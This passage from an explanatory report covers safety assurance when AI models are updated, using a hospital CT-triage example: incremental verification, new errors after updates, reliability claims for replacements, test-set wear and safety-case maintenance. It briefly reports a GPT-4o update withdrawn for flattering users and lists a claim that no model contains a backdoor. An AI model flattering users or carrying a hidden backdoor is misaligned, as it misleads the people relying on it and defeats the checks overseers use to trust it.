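| Small photographs, deeper network | 6,756 | 3.2 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

The hardest proofs sped up the most. The time for one fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up, while many easy proofs got no faster. After random changes of 10%, four of the five networks took longer to verify with the old tree than without it, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues expect practical updates such as fine-tuning to change a network less than even the 2% random changes do. But they did not measure the speed-up on fine-tuned networks, and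 the hospital's fine-tuning may change its models more than rounding does.

The old and new networks must also have the same architecture, so a replacement built from a different base model would need a proof from scratch. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later extension that uses the old tree to estimate whether the verifier needs to expand each branch and, if so, how far.

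### Proofs that allow for later changes

A verifier can also prove a property for a whole range of weights in advance. The tiny network has weights of −2 and 1 in its neurons, and it adds their results using two weights of 1. Suppose each weight can vary by up to 0.1. In the left half of the region, the first neuron is then at most 2.1 × 5 = 10.5, and the output is at most 1.1 × 10.5 = 11.55. In the right half, the output is at most 1.1 × (2.1 + 3.3) = 5.94. After an update, the verifier only has to check that the weights are still within these ranges. If they are, no new proof is needed.

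If the weights can vary by 0.2, the bound in the left half rises to 1.2 × 11 = 13.2, and the proof fails. Some networks in this wider range do exceed 12. In larger networks, wide ranges can also loosen the bounds so much that a proof fails even though every network in the range is safe.

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the verifier can reuse stored bounds for the earlier layers and recalculate only the last layer's. Ugare and colleagues also prove how much the last layer can change with the old splits still guaranteed to work. In the tiny network, the output is at most 10, which is 2 below the limit. The neurons' combined output is also at most 10, so the last layer's weights can change by up to 2/10 = 0.2 (measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

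Wei and Liu tested these shortcuts on a four-layer network that predicts a person's movements for a robot and keeps learning during use. The average times per new proof were as follows.

| Method | Time when all layers change | Time when only the last layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 11.6 s | 11.4 s |
| Reuse the splits | 3.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Reuse the splits and allow ranges of weights | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
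| Also recalculate only the last layer | not applicable | 0.12 s |

The combined methods were therefore about 27 times faster when all layers changed and 94 times faster when only the last layer did. But the weights changed by only about 0.0005 at each step, and adapting a model to a new hospital may change them far more. With or without the shortcuts, the proofs covered only 93% to 94% of the input region, so the property might be false somewhere in the rest.

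### Proving how far two networks differ

Some verifiers bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs instead of bounding each output separately. Suppose the tiny network's first weight changes from −2 to −2.1. Before any splitting, the verifier bounds the old output between 0 and 13 and the new one between 0 and 13.5. These ranges show only that the outputs differ by at most 13.5. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron shows that the first neurons differ by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the second neurons not at all, so the outputs differ by at most 0.5. Since the old output never exceeds 10, the new one never exceeds 10.5.

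Ugare and colleagues describe ReluDiff, a tool that calculates such bounds and splits the input region when they are too loose. They suggest their own method could speed up ReluDiff when a developer has to compare several updated networks.

A bound on the difference can help check whether an update causes new errors. If a classifier's score can change by at most 0.05 in a region, the new version must give the same answer wherever the old score was more than 0.05 from the cut-off. The hospital would then know that the update had caused no new errors on those inputs, though any old errors would remain.

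### Reusing work on an unchanged network

Other methods save time when a developer has several questions about the same network. These methods and the ones for updated networks are both called "incremental verification". *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible. In the tiny network, for example, the two neurons can never both be on, because one is on only when x is negative and the other only when x is positive. The verifier can skip that combination in every later question about the same region or a smaller part of it.

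An update to the network may make this record wrong. If the second neuron were changed to calculate max(0, x + 1), both neurons would be on for any x between −1 and 0. A verifier that still skipped this combination could miss a real violation, whereas IVAN checks all cases again.

Elsaleh and colleagues measured the largest speed-up, 1.92 times, on proofs about a spacecraft-docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly split difficult regions into smaller ones. The speed-up was 1.35 times on a digit classifier, where they searched for the largest pixel change that left each answer the same.

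*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) reuses bounds from a network's intermediate layers. The verifier can stop early if the values for a new question fall inside a range it has already shown to be safe. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's idea of a stored tree to successive questions about one network. None of these three methods was designed to carry a proof over to a fine-tuned model.

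### How much current proofs can cover

The networks in a yearly competition between verifiers give an idea of what researchers consider feasible to verify. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Verifiers had to check it against changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The competition also included vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. One set of tasks used two that its designers had kept small because transformers are hard to verify. They had at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The language models in the safety experiments described earlier averaged 7.6 billion parameters, about 55 times as many as the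 largest network in the competition.

The competition may include tasks that the verifiers could not solve. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026, so the largest networks in the competition may have grown since. Proving useful properties of a whole language model would still take an enormous advance.

Verifiers can also contain mistakes. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One 2025 entrant bases its "proofs" on sampling, and its developer describes them as high-confidence but unsound. A developer using a verifier should therefore check what kind of guarantee it gives, and may want to confirm important proofs with a second verifier.

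A developer also has to express the property as a formula. This is feasible for some engineering systems. For example, the competition included checks that a network's predictions for a power grid respect the limits of its transmission lines, and that a network estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part gives a value in the expected range. But nobody can write a formula for "every scan that shows a small bleed". The hospital can only take a particular scan and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the model's answer. If the model misses the bleed in that scan, the proof would show that it also misses it in all the slightly changed versions.

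The regions in such proofs are tiny compared with real operating conditions. The National Academies committee observed that images lie far apart in raw pixels, so the next patient's scan will almost certainly be outside every region the hospital has checked. Proofs around 500 known scans therefore do not reduce the number of new scans the hospital has to test. A proof can only replace tests if it covers a known share of actual use. That is more realistic for the collision-avoidance network, which has just five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. With so few inputs, a proof can cover whole ranges of flight conditions.

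Wei and Liu suggest checking the area around each input as it arrives. One check of their image classifier took about 64 seconds from scratch. Reusing the splits cut this to 37 seconds for a gradually dimming picture, but consecutive patients' scans are less alike. A delay of a minute would be acceptable in a hospital but not in a moving car. If the check showed that a slight change to a scan would reverse the classifier's answer, the hospital could send the scan to a radiologist immediately, though a stable answer could still be wrong.

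## How replacing one model can make a system worse

The hospital's third inference was that replacing a model with a better version makes the system safer. Suppose a seller improves one of the hospital's three models, and the hospital tests both versions on the same 10,000 dangerous scans. The old version misses 500 and the new one misses 400.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
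|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version misses | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixes 250 misses but introduces 150 new ones on scans that the old version caught. This is an improvement if every miss is equally harmful, but it does more harm than good if the new misses are on average more than about 1.7 times (250/150) as harmful as the fixed ones. This could happen if the old version missed small kidney stones and the new one misses ruptured spleens. Radiologists may also have learned which scans the old version handled badly, and they will not yet know the new version's weaknesses.

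The update can also make the majority vote worse. Suppose the other two models already caught all 250 scans that the updated model newly catches, so the vote never missed them. Suppose also that for 100 of the 150 scans that the updated model newly misses, exactly one of the other two models misses the scan too. The vote used to catch those 100 scans but now misses them, because two of the three models miss each one. The system therefore misses 100 more scans than before, even though the updated model misses 100 fewer.

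### Comparing two versions on the same scans

McNemar's test compares two versions using only the cases on which one is right and the other wrong. In the example there are 400 of these. If the versions were equally good, each case would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(250 − 150)² / (250 + 150) = 25.

If the versions were equally good, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 25 less than one time in a million, so the average gain is almost certainly real.

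With 500 dangerous scans, the hospital should expect about 12.5 repairs and 7.5 new errors. Suppose the versions differ on exactly 20 scans. The new version would have to be right on at least 15 of them for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the chance of that is only about 18%. It is just as likely to be right on 10 or fewer and look no better than the old version. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the hospital needs about 3,100 dangerous scans. If it tested each version on a separate set, it would need about 6,700 scans per set, because one set might be harder than the other.

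Even so, 500 scans would almost certainly reveal some new errors, and radiologists can examine each one. If several involve the same condition or scanner, the hospital has found a problem that doesn't show up in the average.

Testing language models takes more runs because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. When they picked one random answer per question, 27 of 500 knowledge questions went from wrong to right between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 20 went from right to wrong. A fair coin tossed 47 times would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time. Using all 50 answers, they found that average accuracy had risen by 2.3 percentage points, while 8.2% of the questions had become reliably easier and 5.0% reliably harder, meaning that the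 chance of a correct answer had changed by at least 20 percentage points and by more than luck would explain.

Across all the comparisons, single answers suggested 175 new errors, but only 87 were on questions that had become reliably harder. A developer should therefore repeat a question several times before investigating an apparent new error. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so the hospital can skip this step.

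### How often updates cause new errors

Research on this problem began with image classifiers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an error that a new model makes on an input the old model got right. The paper compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on about 3%.

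In *MUSCLE*, a 2024 study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues examined the hospital's situation more directly. They replaced the base model under a fine-tuned language model and repeated the fine-tuning with the same data and method. New errors were most common when the update improved accuracy little or not at all.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to rate how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the ratings with human ones. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model.

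| Update | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | New errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image network, retrained (Yan and colleagues) | Labelling photographs | 78.3% | 78.3% | about 5.2% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | Everyday physical reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 (Echterhoff and colleagues) | Choosing a sentence's ending | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% |
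| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (Xu and Wu) | Following detailed instructions | 62.8% | 64.6% | 8.3% (reliable ones only) |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini (Yu and colleagues) | Rating search results | 56–60% | 36–39% | 28.0% |

The 28.0% must be a share of all ratings, not of the old model's correct ratings as Yu and colleagues describe it, since accuracy fell by about 21 points. The newer model therefore made errors on nearly half of the ratings its predecessor got right. Smaller updates did much less damage. Google's update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused new errors on only 2.3% of ratings.

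These rates come from tests that were difficult for the models. Xu and Wu chose such tests because a question that every version answers correctly cannot reveal a change. A developer with an easier task should expect fewer new errors, but cannot assume there will be none.

The number of new errors also depends on how often the two versions fail together. If the versions in the hospital example failed independently, the new one would miss 4% of the 9,500 scans that the old one caught, or 380. The actual number is 150, because the versions tend to miss the same scans. A replacement that repeats its predecessor's mistakes causes fewer new errors, but it would add little to an ensemble that already contained the old version.

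### Reducing and catching new errors

Developers can train a new model to preserve what the old one got right. Yan and colleagues' most successful method for a single model penalised the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty on training images that the old one had labelled correctly. This reduced new errors from 6.4% to 2.4% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Using an ensemble for both the old and new versions reduced new errors to 1.7%, but the ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters. Averaging several models reduces the random variation between training runs, so two ensembles differ less than two single models.

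Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. In an extra round of fine-tuning, they steered the new model towards the old model's predictions wherever the new model predicted the wrong word, and towards the ordinary updated model's predictions elsewhere. Even in the best case, this removed less than half of the new errors. On the sentence-ending test, Llama 2's new errors fell from 10.3% to 6.1% and its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, but Phi 2's new errors increased slightly.

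A system might instead try to recognise new errors as they happen. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested possible warning signs on five updates of open models. On a large multiple-choice test, among questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence was a good sign of a new error, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But in normal use nobody knows which questions the old model would get right, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Other signals worked better for programming, and none was best for every task or update.

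Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This fixed some new errors but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small programming test.

The hospital could run both versions and raise an alarm if either does. In the example, this system would miss only the 250 scans that both versions miss, compared with 400 for the new version alone, but it would raise more false alarms. Running both for a trial period would also show radiologists where the versions disagree. Going back to the old version would remove the 150 new errors but bring back the 250 that the new version fixed.

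### What the old version's record can support

The hospital may have years of experience with the old version and good reasons to think the new one is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how far this supports a claim about the replacement. Let p be the old system's chance of failing when it has to act, and c the assessors' confidence that the new system is no worse. If they know p exactly but have not tested the new system, its expected chance of failure could be as high as

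c × p + (1 − c).

The second term is large because the calculation assumes that the new system, if worse, would fail every time. It assumes this because the assessors have not said how bad a worse system might be. For the hospital, with p = 5% and c = 90%, the bound is 14.5%. Even if the hospital were certain that the new version was no worse, it could claim only the old version's 5%, because the new version might be no better.

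Tests of the new system quickly rule out the most extreme possibilities. Suppose the assessors are 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse.

| Tests of the new system, all successful | Highest expected chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

However many tests succeed, the bound never falls below the 0.1% claimed for the old system, because the assessors have left open the possibility that the old system is exactly that unreliable and the new one is no better. To bring the bound below 0.1%, they need evidence that the old system may be much more reliable than claimed. If they were also 50% confident that the old system was perfect, 10,000 successful tests would reduce the bound to 0.0037%. That confidence is conceivable for a simple shutdown system in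 a power station, but not for a model that is known to miss scans.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic to start with the same beliefs about a new system's failure rate as about the old one's and then update them with test results, even when assessors are certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If the same is true of the new system, 300 successful tests practically rule out 10%, leaving an expected rate of 0.1%. But the new system might instead have a rate of 0.5% in the case where the old one's is 10%. It would then be much better than the old system, but its failures would be much harder to find by testing. After the same 300 successes, its expected failure rate would be 0.19%, almost twice as high.

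The error can grow with more testing. In one of the paper's examples, after 100,000 successful tests, the optimistic method gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the cautious method gives 2.6. The old version's record is therefore a useful starting point, but the claim that the new version is better needs separate evidence.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, the same mathematics applies when engineers move unchanged software to conditions they believe are no harder than the original ones. They cite the use of the Ariane 4 measuring unit on Ariane 5 as a case where this belief was wrong.

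### Settings that fit only the old model

A new component can meet its specification better than the old one and still make the system less reliable, because the specification may omit something the rest of the system depends on. When the component is a trained model, the rest of the system often contains settings tuned to the old version.

The cut-off for an alarm is one such setting. Suppose the new version separates dangerous scans from harmless ones more accurately but gives lower scores overall. With a cut-off of 0.4 it would catch 96% of dangerous scans, but with the old cut-off of 0.5 it catches only 90%. The hospital would miss more dangerous scans than before until it lowered the cut-off.

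Averaging has the same weakness. In an earlier example, three models scored a scan at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, and the average of 0.6 raised an alarm. Suppose a new version of the third model is less overconfident and scores the scan at 0.55. It still identifies the scan as dangerous, but the average is now 0.48 and the system raises no alarm. Voting weights based on the old version's error rates may need changing for the same reason.

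Programs that read a language model's output often expect an exact format. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking tolerated small differences in formatting. Out of 15,000 answers, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while answers that were wrong in other ways rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. A person reading the answers might not notice a decline, but a program that rejects badly formatted answers would fail more often.

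Prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, can also work better with one version of a model than another. The GPT-5 Mini update that worsened results so much in Yu and colleagues' experiment was tested with a prompt asking for a single rating. With a prompt that had the model answer a list of questions about each passage, the same update raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.1% on one set of queries and from 50.4% to 51.4% on another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) therefore advises against judging a new model with a prompt that does not suit it. But once a developer rewrites the prompt, the comparison is between two combinations of model and prompt, and the test results for the old combination do not apply to the new model or the new prompt.

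A system may depend on things the old model did without being asked. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that after a model update, compliance with a requirement was almost twice as likely to fall sharply if the prompt did not state the requirement. Answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May 2024 version, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A hospital that relies on a model to mention uncertainty in every report should write that requirement down and test it, even if the current model does so unprompted.

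### An update that changes systems nobody touched

Such settings can also link products from different companies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from four different suppliers. Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation. Doctors use its score to plan the operation.
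- System B monitors the patient during the operation and suggests how much anaesthetic to give. It is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches for signs of deterioration on the ward. It raises an alarm sooner for patients whom System A rated as high-risk, and later for low-risk patients, to spare staff from false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and decide when patients can go home, partly on the basis of System C's estimates.

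The supplier of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update makes A more accurate for elderly people and falls within a plan for changes that the supplier declared in advance. But A now gives high-risk scores to a different group of patients. Systems B and C may therefore receive inputs outside the range on which their suppliers validated them, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Any error in C's estimates then passes to D.

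Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the hospital's patients deteriorate after surgery, and that System A rated 800 of them high-risk and 200 low-risk. System C misses 2% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group, or 36 patients in all. The updated System A correctly lowers its rating for many elderly patients who recover well, but it also moves 100 of the 1,000 who deteriorate from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. If System C's miss rates stay the same, it misses 14 high-risk and 30 low-risk patients, or 44 in all.

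Testing System A alone would not reveal the eight additional misses, and the suppliers of B, C and D may not know about the update. The hospital could find the misses by running stored patient records through the whole chain with the old and new versions of A. For System B, this would show only that its advice had changed, because stored records cannot show how a patient would have reacted to a different dose.

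### Changes the user does not control

Customers who use a model through a provider's interface often cannot choose when it changes.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured flattery.

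A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving systems had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

Providers can also reduce costs by rounding a model's weights (quantisation). This changes most scores only slightly, but a scan that scored 0.503 might score 0.497 and fall below the cut-off. Other scans may rise above it, so the average can stay the same while individual answers change.

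Finally, providers retire old versions. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied changes to public software that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the changes that replaced a retired model came after the provider had shut it down. Of these late changes, 45% were planned and mentioned no fault, so not all of the applications had failed. Longer notice seemed to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing one service, about 13% of developers' changes came late, compared with 86% to 97% for three Anthropic models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice. Moving off the OpenAI service required developers to rewrite code rather than just change a model name, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

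In about 8% of the genuine replacements that Kim's reviewers examined, the software concealed the failure. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Similar behavior would be dangerous in a hospital if software treated a failed request as a scan with no findings. The software should instead report an error and send the scan to a radiologist.

### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

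A customer can save a set of inputs with the model's answers, send the same inputs regularly, and compare the results. If an image classifier's scores were perfectly repeatable before, a change in the score of even one stored scan suggests that something has changed. The customer should save the scores as well as the yes-or-no answers, because most small changes do not move a score across the cut-off.

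If the answers vary from run to run, the customer has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time, and an update raises this to 60%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 385 answers from before the update and 385 from after it. Using many different questions improves the chance that an update will strongly affect the answers to at least some of them.

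Average scores on a large test can be much steadier. When Yu and colleagues repeated one of their tests three times with each Gemini Flash version, the results typically varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. A drop of one percentage point on such a test would therefore be strong evidence of a change.

Faults that affect few requests are harder to detect. If a customer had sent 100 test requests on a day when Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of traffic at random, the chance of at least one reaching a wrongly configured server would have been only 55%, and the answer from that server might still have looked normal.

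A positive result shows that the model, or the way the provider runs it, has changed. The change may not have made the model less safe, but the customer's earlier test results may no longer apply, so the customer has to decide whether to keep using the model while repeating the tests.

### How a test set wears out

Reusing one test set for frequent updates can hide a model's errors if the test cases end up in its training data. Suppose the hospital tests every version on the same 500 dangerous scans, the current version misses 25 of them, and the hospital sends those 25 to the seller as examples. If the seller trains the next version on them, it may get all 500 right and still miss 5% of new patients' dangerous scans.

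The same thing can happen without anyone training on the test cases. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio moves its prompts to a new model. Developers run a set of tests, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then run a second set of regression tests. This process cut the work from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. But after several rounds, a perfect result on the first set shows mainly that the developers have fitted the prompts to those tests. If they also rewrite prompts after failures in the regression tests, those tests become less useful as an independent check too.

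The hospital can slow this down by revealing only whether a version passed. Suppose it plans to test ten versions, and the seller can use each result in designing the next. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each result of the first test), four possible third versions, and so on up to 512 possible tenth versions, for a total of 1,023. To keep the overall chance of passing an inadequate version below 5%, the hospital must ensure that each inadequate version has at most a 0.05/1,023 chance of passing. For a claimed miss rate below 1%, a version must then get through 988 dangerous scans without a miss. Testing a single version would take 299 scans, and using a fresh test set for each of the ten would take 2,990. If the hospital also reveals scores or individual misses, the number of possible versions grows much faster, and the required test set soon becomes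 impractically large.

Even a secret test set becomes outdated as the hospital buys new scanners and its patients change. The hospital therefore needs a supply of recent scans that no developer has seen. It can keep using the old scans to check whether earlier faults have returned, but not to estimate how many scans showing a dangerous condition the next version will miss.

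## Building a safety case from parts and keeping it valid

The hospital will change its models, scanners and working practices many times, and each time it has to decide which earlier test results are still valid. To do this reliably, it needs a record of what each result supports and depends on, which a safety case can provide.

### What a supplier can guarantee

The seller of a base model can guarantee only how the model itself behaves, and only under stated assumptions. For example, it might guarantee that the model misses fewer than 5% of dangerous scans, provided that the patients are adults and the slices are no more than 3 mm thick. A hospital that uses the model then has to show that its own scans meet those conditions. If the hospital uses 5 mm slices, the guarantee does not cover its scans, even if it is true.

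*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a chain of such cases. A supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer claims that the whole system is safe for its intended use, and an operator claims that it is safe in actual use. The manufacturer can build on its suppliers' cases, and the assumptions link one case to the next. The hospital in the running example is an operator and also a manufacturer, because it fine-tunes and combines the models itself.

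Guarantees about three separate models do not amount to a guarantee about the ensemble, because they do not cover joint failures. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge that diverse components probably make a system much safer but add much less to confidence in its safety case, because the size of the benefit is so hard to show. When engineers can assure a component only weakly, Bloomfield and Rushby want another part of the system to compensate, such as a simple guard that engineers can check thoroughly. The hospital's timer is such a guard, and it moves any scan to the front of the queue after an hour.

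The assumptions that link components deserve as much attention as the tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from wrong or missing requirements, and none from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. For example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software.

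### Precedents for reused software

Makers of medical devices have long used software that somebody else wrote for other purposes. The standard IEC 62304 calls it software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. According to *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021), the manufacturer must specify what the software has to do and what hardware it needs, plan how to integrate and test it, and manage its risks. The manufacturer must also keep a register of such software, monitor the faults that the maintainers publish, and assess the risk from each change.

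Stirbu and colleagues argue that a third-party model counts as software of unknown provenance (SOUP) whether the manufacturer builds it into the product, calls it as an outside service or loads it as data. They also want the model's developer to document its input data, algorithm design and output decisions.

Pretrained models fit the category badly because the duty to follow published faults is hard to apply to them. A fault in an ordinary library is a departure from its specification, so the maintainers can recognise it and list it. Nobody has written a specification for how a general image model should treat small bleeds, so a missed bleed will not appear on any list of faults. Even when a fault in the original model is published, fine-tuning may have removed it from the hospital's version.

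St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, also consider the traditional SOUP requirements inadequate, and report that the European and international standards now in development do not cover pretrained models. When they quizzed 44 people at a medical device security conference in October 2025, 34% classed a pretrained model as SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". The quiz was small and the options overlapped, since an AI component can also be SOUP, but the answers suggest that the industry has no settled view.

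In the car industry, ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a part as a "safety element out of context", before knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this process laborious for an electric motor. The supplier makes justified assumptions about the vehicle and derives the safety requirements from them, as Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, a safety manual then lists the constraints and tasks for whoever integrates the part.

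A safety manual would suit the hospital better than a model card. It could state the scanners, slice thicknesses and patient ages that the seller assumed, how to prepare the images, and which fine-tuning methods the seller had tried. But a seller can write such a manual only for a limited family of uses, such as CT scans of adults, not for every use of a general image model. Even with a manual, the hospital would still be altering the inside of the model by fine-tuning it, whereas a car maker does not rewind the coils of the motor it buys.

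### A safety argument for the CT software

Suppose the hospital flags a scan if any of its three models does, and puts flagged scans ahead of unflagged ones. The safety case's top claim is that the software can order the queue for adult patients without a dangerous scan waiting much longer than an hour. The figures are invented, but they match the earlier example in which a tenth of dangerous scans are hard.

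| Claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system misses fewer than 3% of dangerous scans | It missed 7 of 1,000 recent dangerous scans | Patients and scanners stay similar; the labels are right |
| 2. It flags fewer than 15% of harmless scans | It flagged 1,430 of 10,000 | As for claim 1 |
| 3. Radiologists open flagged scans within ten minutes | Records from a trial | The number of flags stays about the same; enough radiologists are on duty |
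| 4. The timer moves every scan that has waited an hour to the front | Code review and tests | The queue software stays the same |
| 5. The running system is the one the hospital tested | Hashes checked at startup | Nobody can alter the files after the check |
| 6. No model contains a backdoor | Sellers' records; backdoor scans | The records are accurate; the scans suit the type of backdoor |

Claims 1 and 3 together mean that a radiologist sees nearly all dangerous scans quickly, and claim 4 covers the ones the models miss. Claim 5 connects the test results to the software in use. Claim 6 has weak support, and the hospital should say so in the safety case.

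Claim 2 is in the argument because too many false alarms would undermine claim 3. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe how a train driver who hears a warning buzzer more often than necessary may start to cancel it by instinct. The buzzer's safety case assumes that drivers react to the warning, so the case can become invalid even if the equipment doesn't change.

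The 7 misses in 1,000 support a miss rate below 1.4% at 95% confidence. This is well inside the 3% limit, and the margin matters when something changes.

### Replacing one base model

One seller now releases an improved base model. The hospital fine-tunes it and swaps it in for one of the three models. Change impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence this swap may have invalidated.

Kelly and McDermid divide the work into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers mark the item the change calls into question and trace upwards to mark every claim that relies on it. If the item is an assumption, they also mark everything beneath the claim it qualifies. This marks everything the change could have damaged through the recorded links, which is usually more than it did damage, so engineers then judge each marked item and record why they clear any of them. In the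 recovery phase, they repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. They may find new evidence, weaken the claim or narrow its conditions, and must then check whether the repair has damaged anything else.

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that marks which claims in a safety case a design change may affect. The example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not open above 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed, and a second switch cuts the power as an additional protection. If the designers remove the switch, the program marks the claims that mention it for revision. It marks a claim about the control unit for rechecking, because the two parts are connected, and clears a claim that has no link to either. The program is designed to mark too much rather than too little, but it can only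 follow recorded links.

Sorting the hospital's safety case in the same way gives the following result.

| Part of the safety case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 (missed scans) | Stands, with less margin | The two unchanged models are enough to support it |
| The result of 7 misses in 1,000 | Falls | It describes the old combination |
| Claim 2 (false alarms) | Falls | The new model might flag any number of harmless scans |
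| Claim 3 (radiologists' response) | Check | It depends on the number of flags |
| Claim 4 (timer) | Stands | The timer does not use the models |
| Claim 5 (tested version) | Falls | The hospital has to test the new combination and record its hashes |
| Claim 6 (backdoors) | Falls for the new model only | The other two files are the same as before |
| Labels on the test scans | Stand | They are facts about the patients |
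| Use of those scans for a new test | Check | The new base model may have seen them in training |

Claim 1 still holds because, under the "any alarm" rule, the system can miss only scans that both unchanged models miss. In the stored results, they both missed the same 17 of the 1,000 scans, which supports a miss rate below 2.6% at 95% confidence, however bad the new model is. This assumes that the new model cannot crash or delay the others. Claim 1 would fail under a majority vote, which could miss every scan that either unchanged model misses, or 83 of the 1,000.

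Kelly and McDermid recommend designing safety arguments with this kind of slack. In their example, a nuclear reactor's control system must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. When engineers found a flaw in the analysis program, the test results still supported the 5-second claim by a wide margin, so the engineers could repeat the analysis without having to defend the system in the meantime.

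The hospital should still test the new combination before using it, partly because claim 2 has no support without a test. The analysis mainly saves the hospital from repeating the work on the timer, the labels and the other two models.

A diagram of the argument does not include every dependency. Kelly and McDermid warn that one piece of evidence may rely on another without any link between them in the safety case. For example, the hospital chose its alarm cut-off from the old model's scores, but this dependency is not in the table of claims.

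### Transfer assurance

Kelly and McDermid wrote for conventional systems. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar process for trained components. The process, named after transfer learning, would reassess only some parts of the safety case, just as developers can retrain only some layers of a network.

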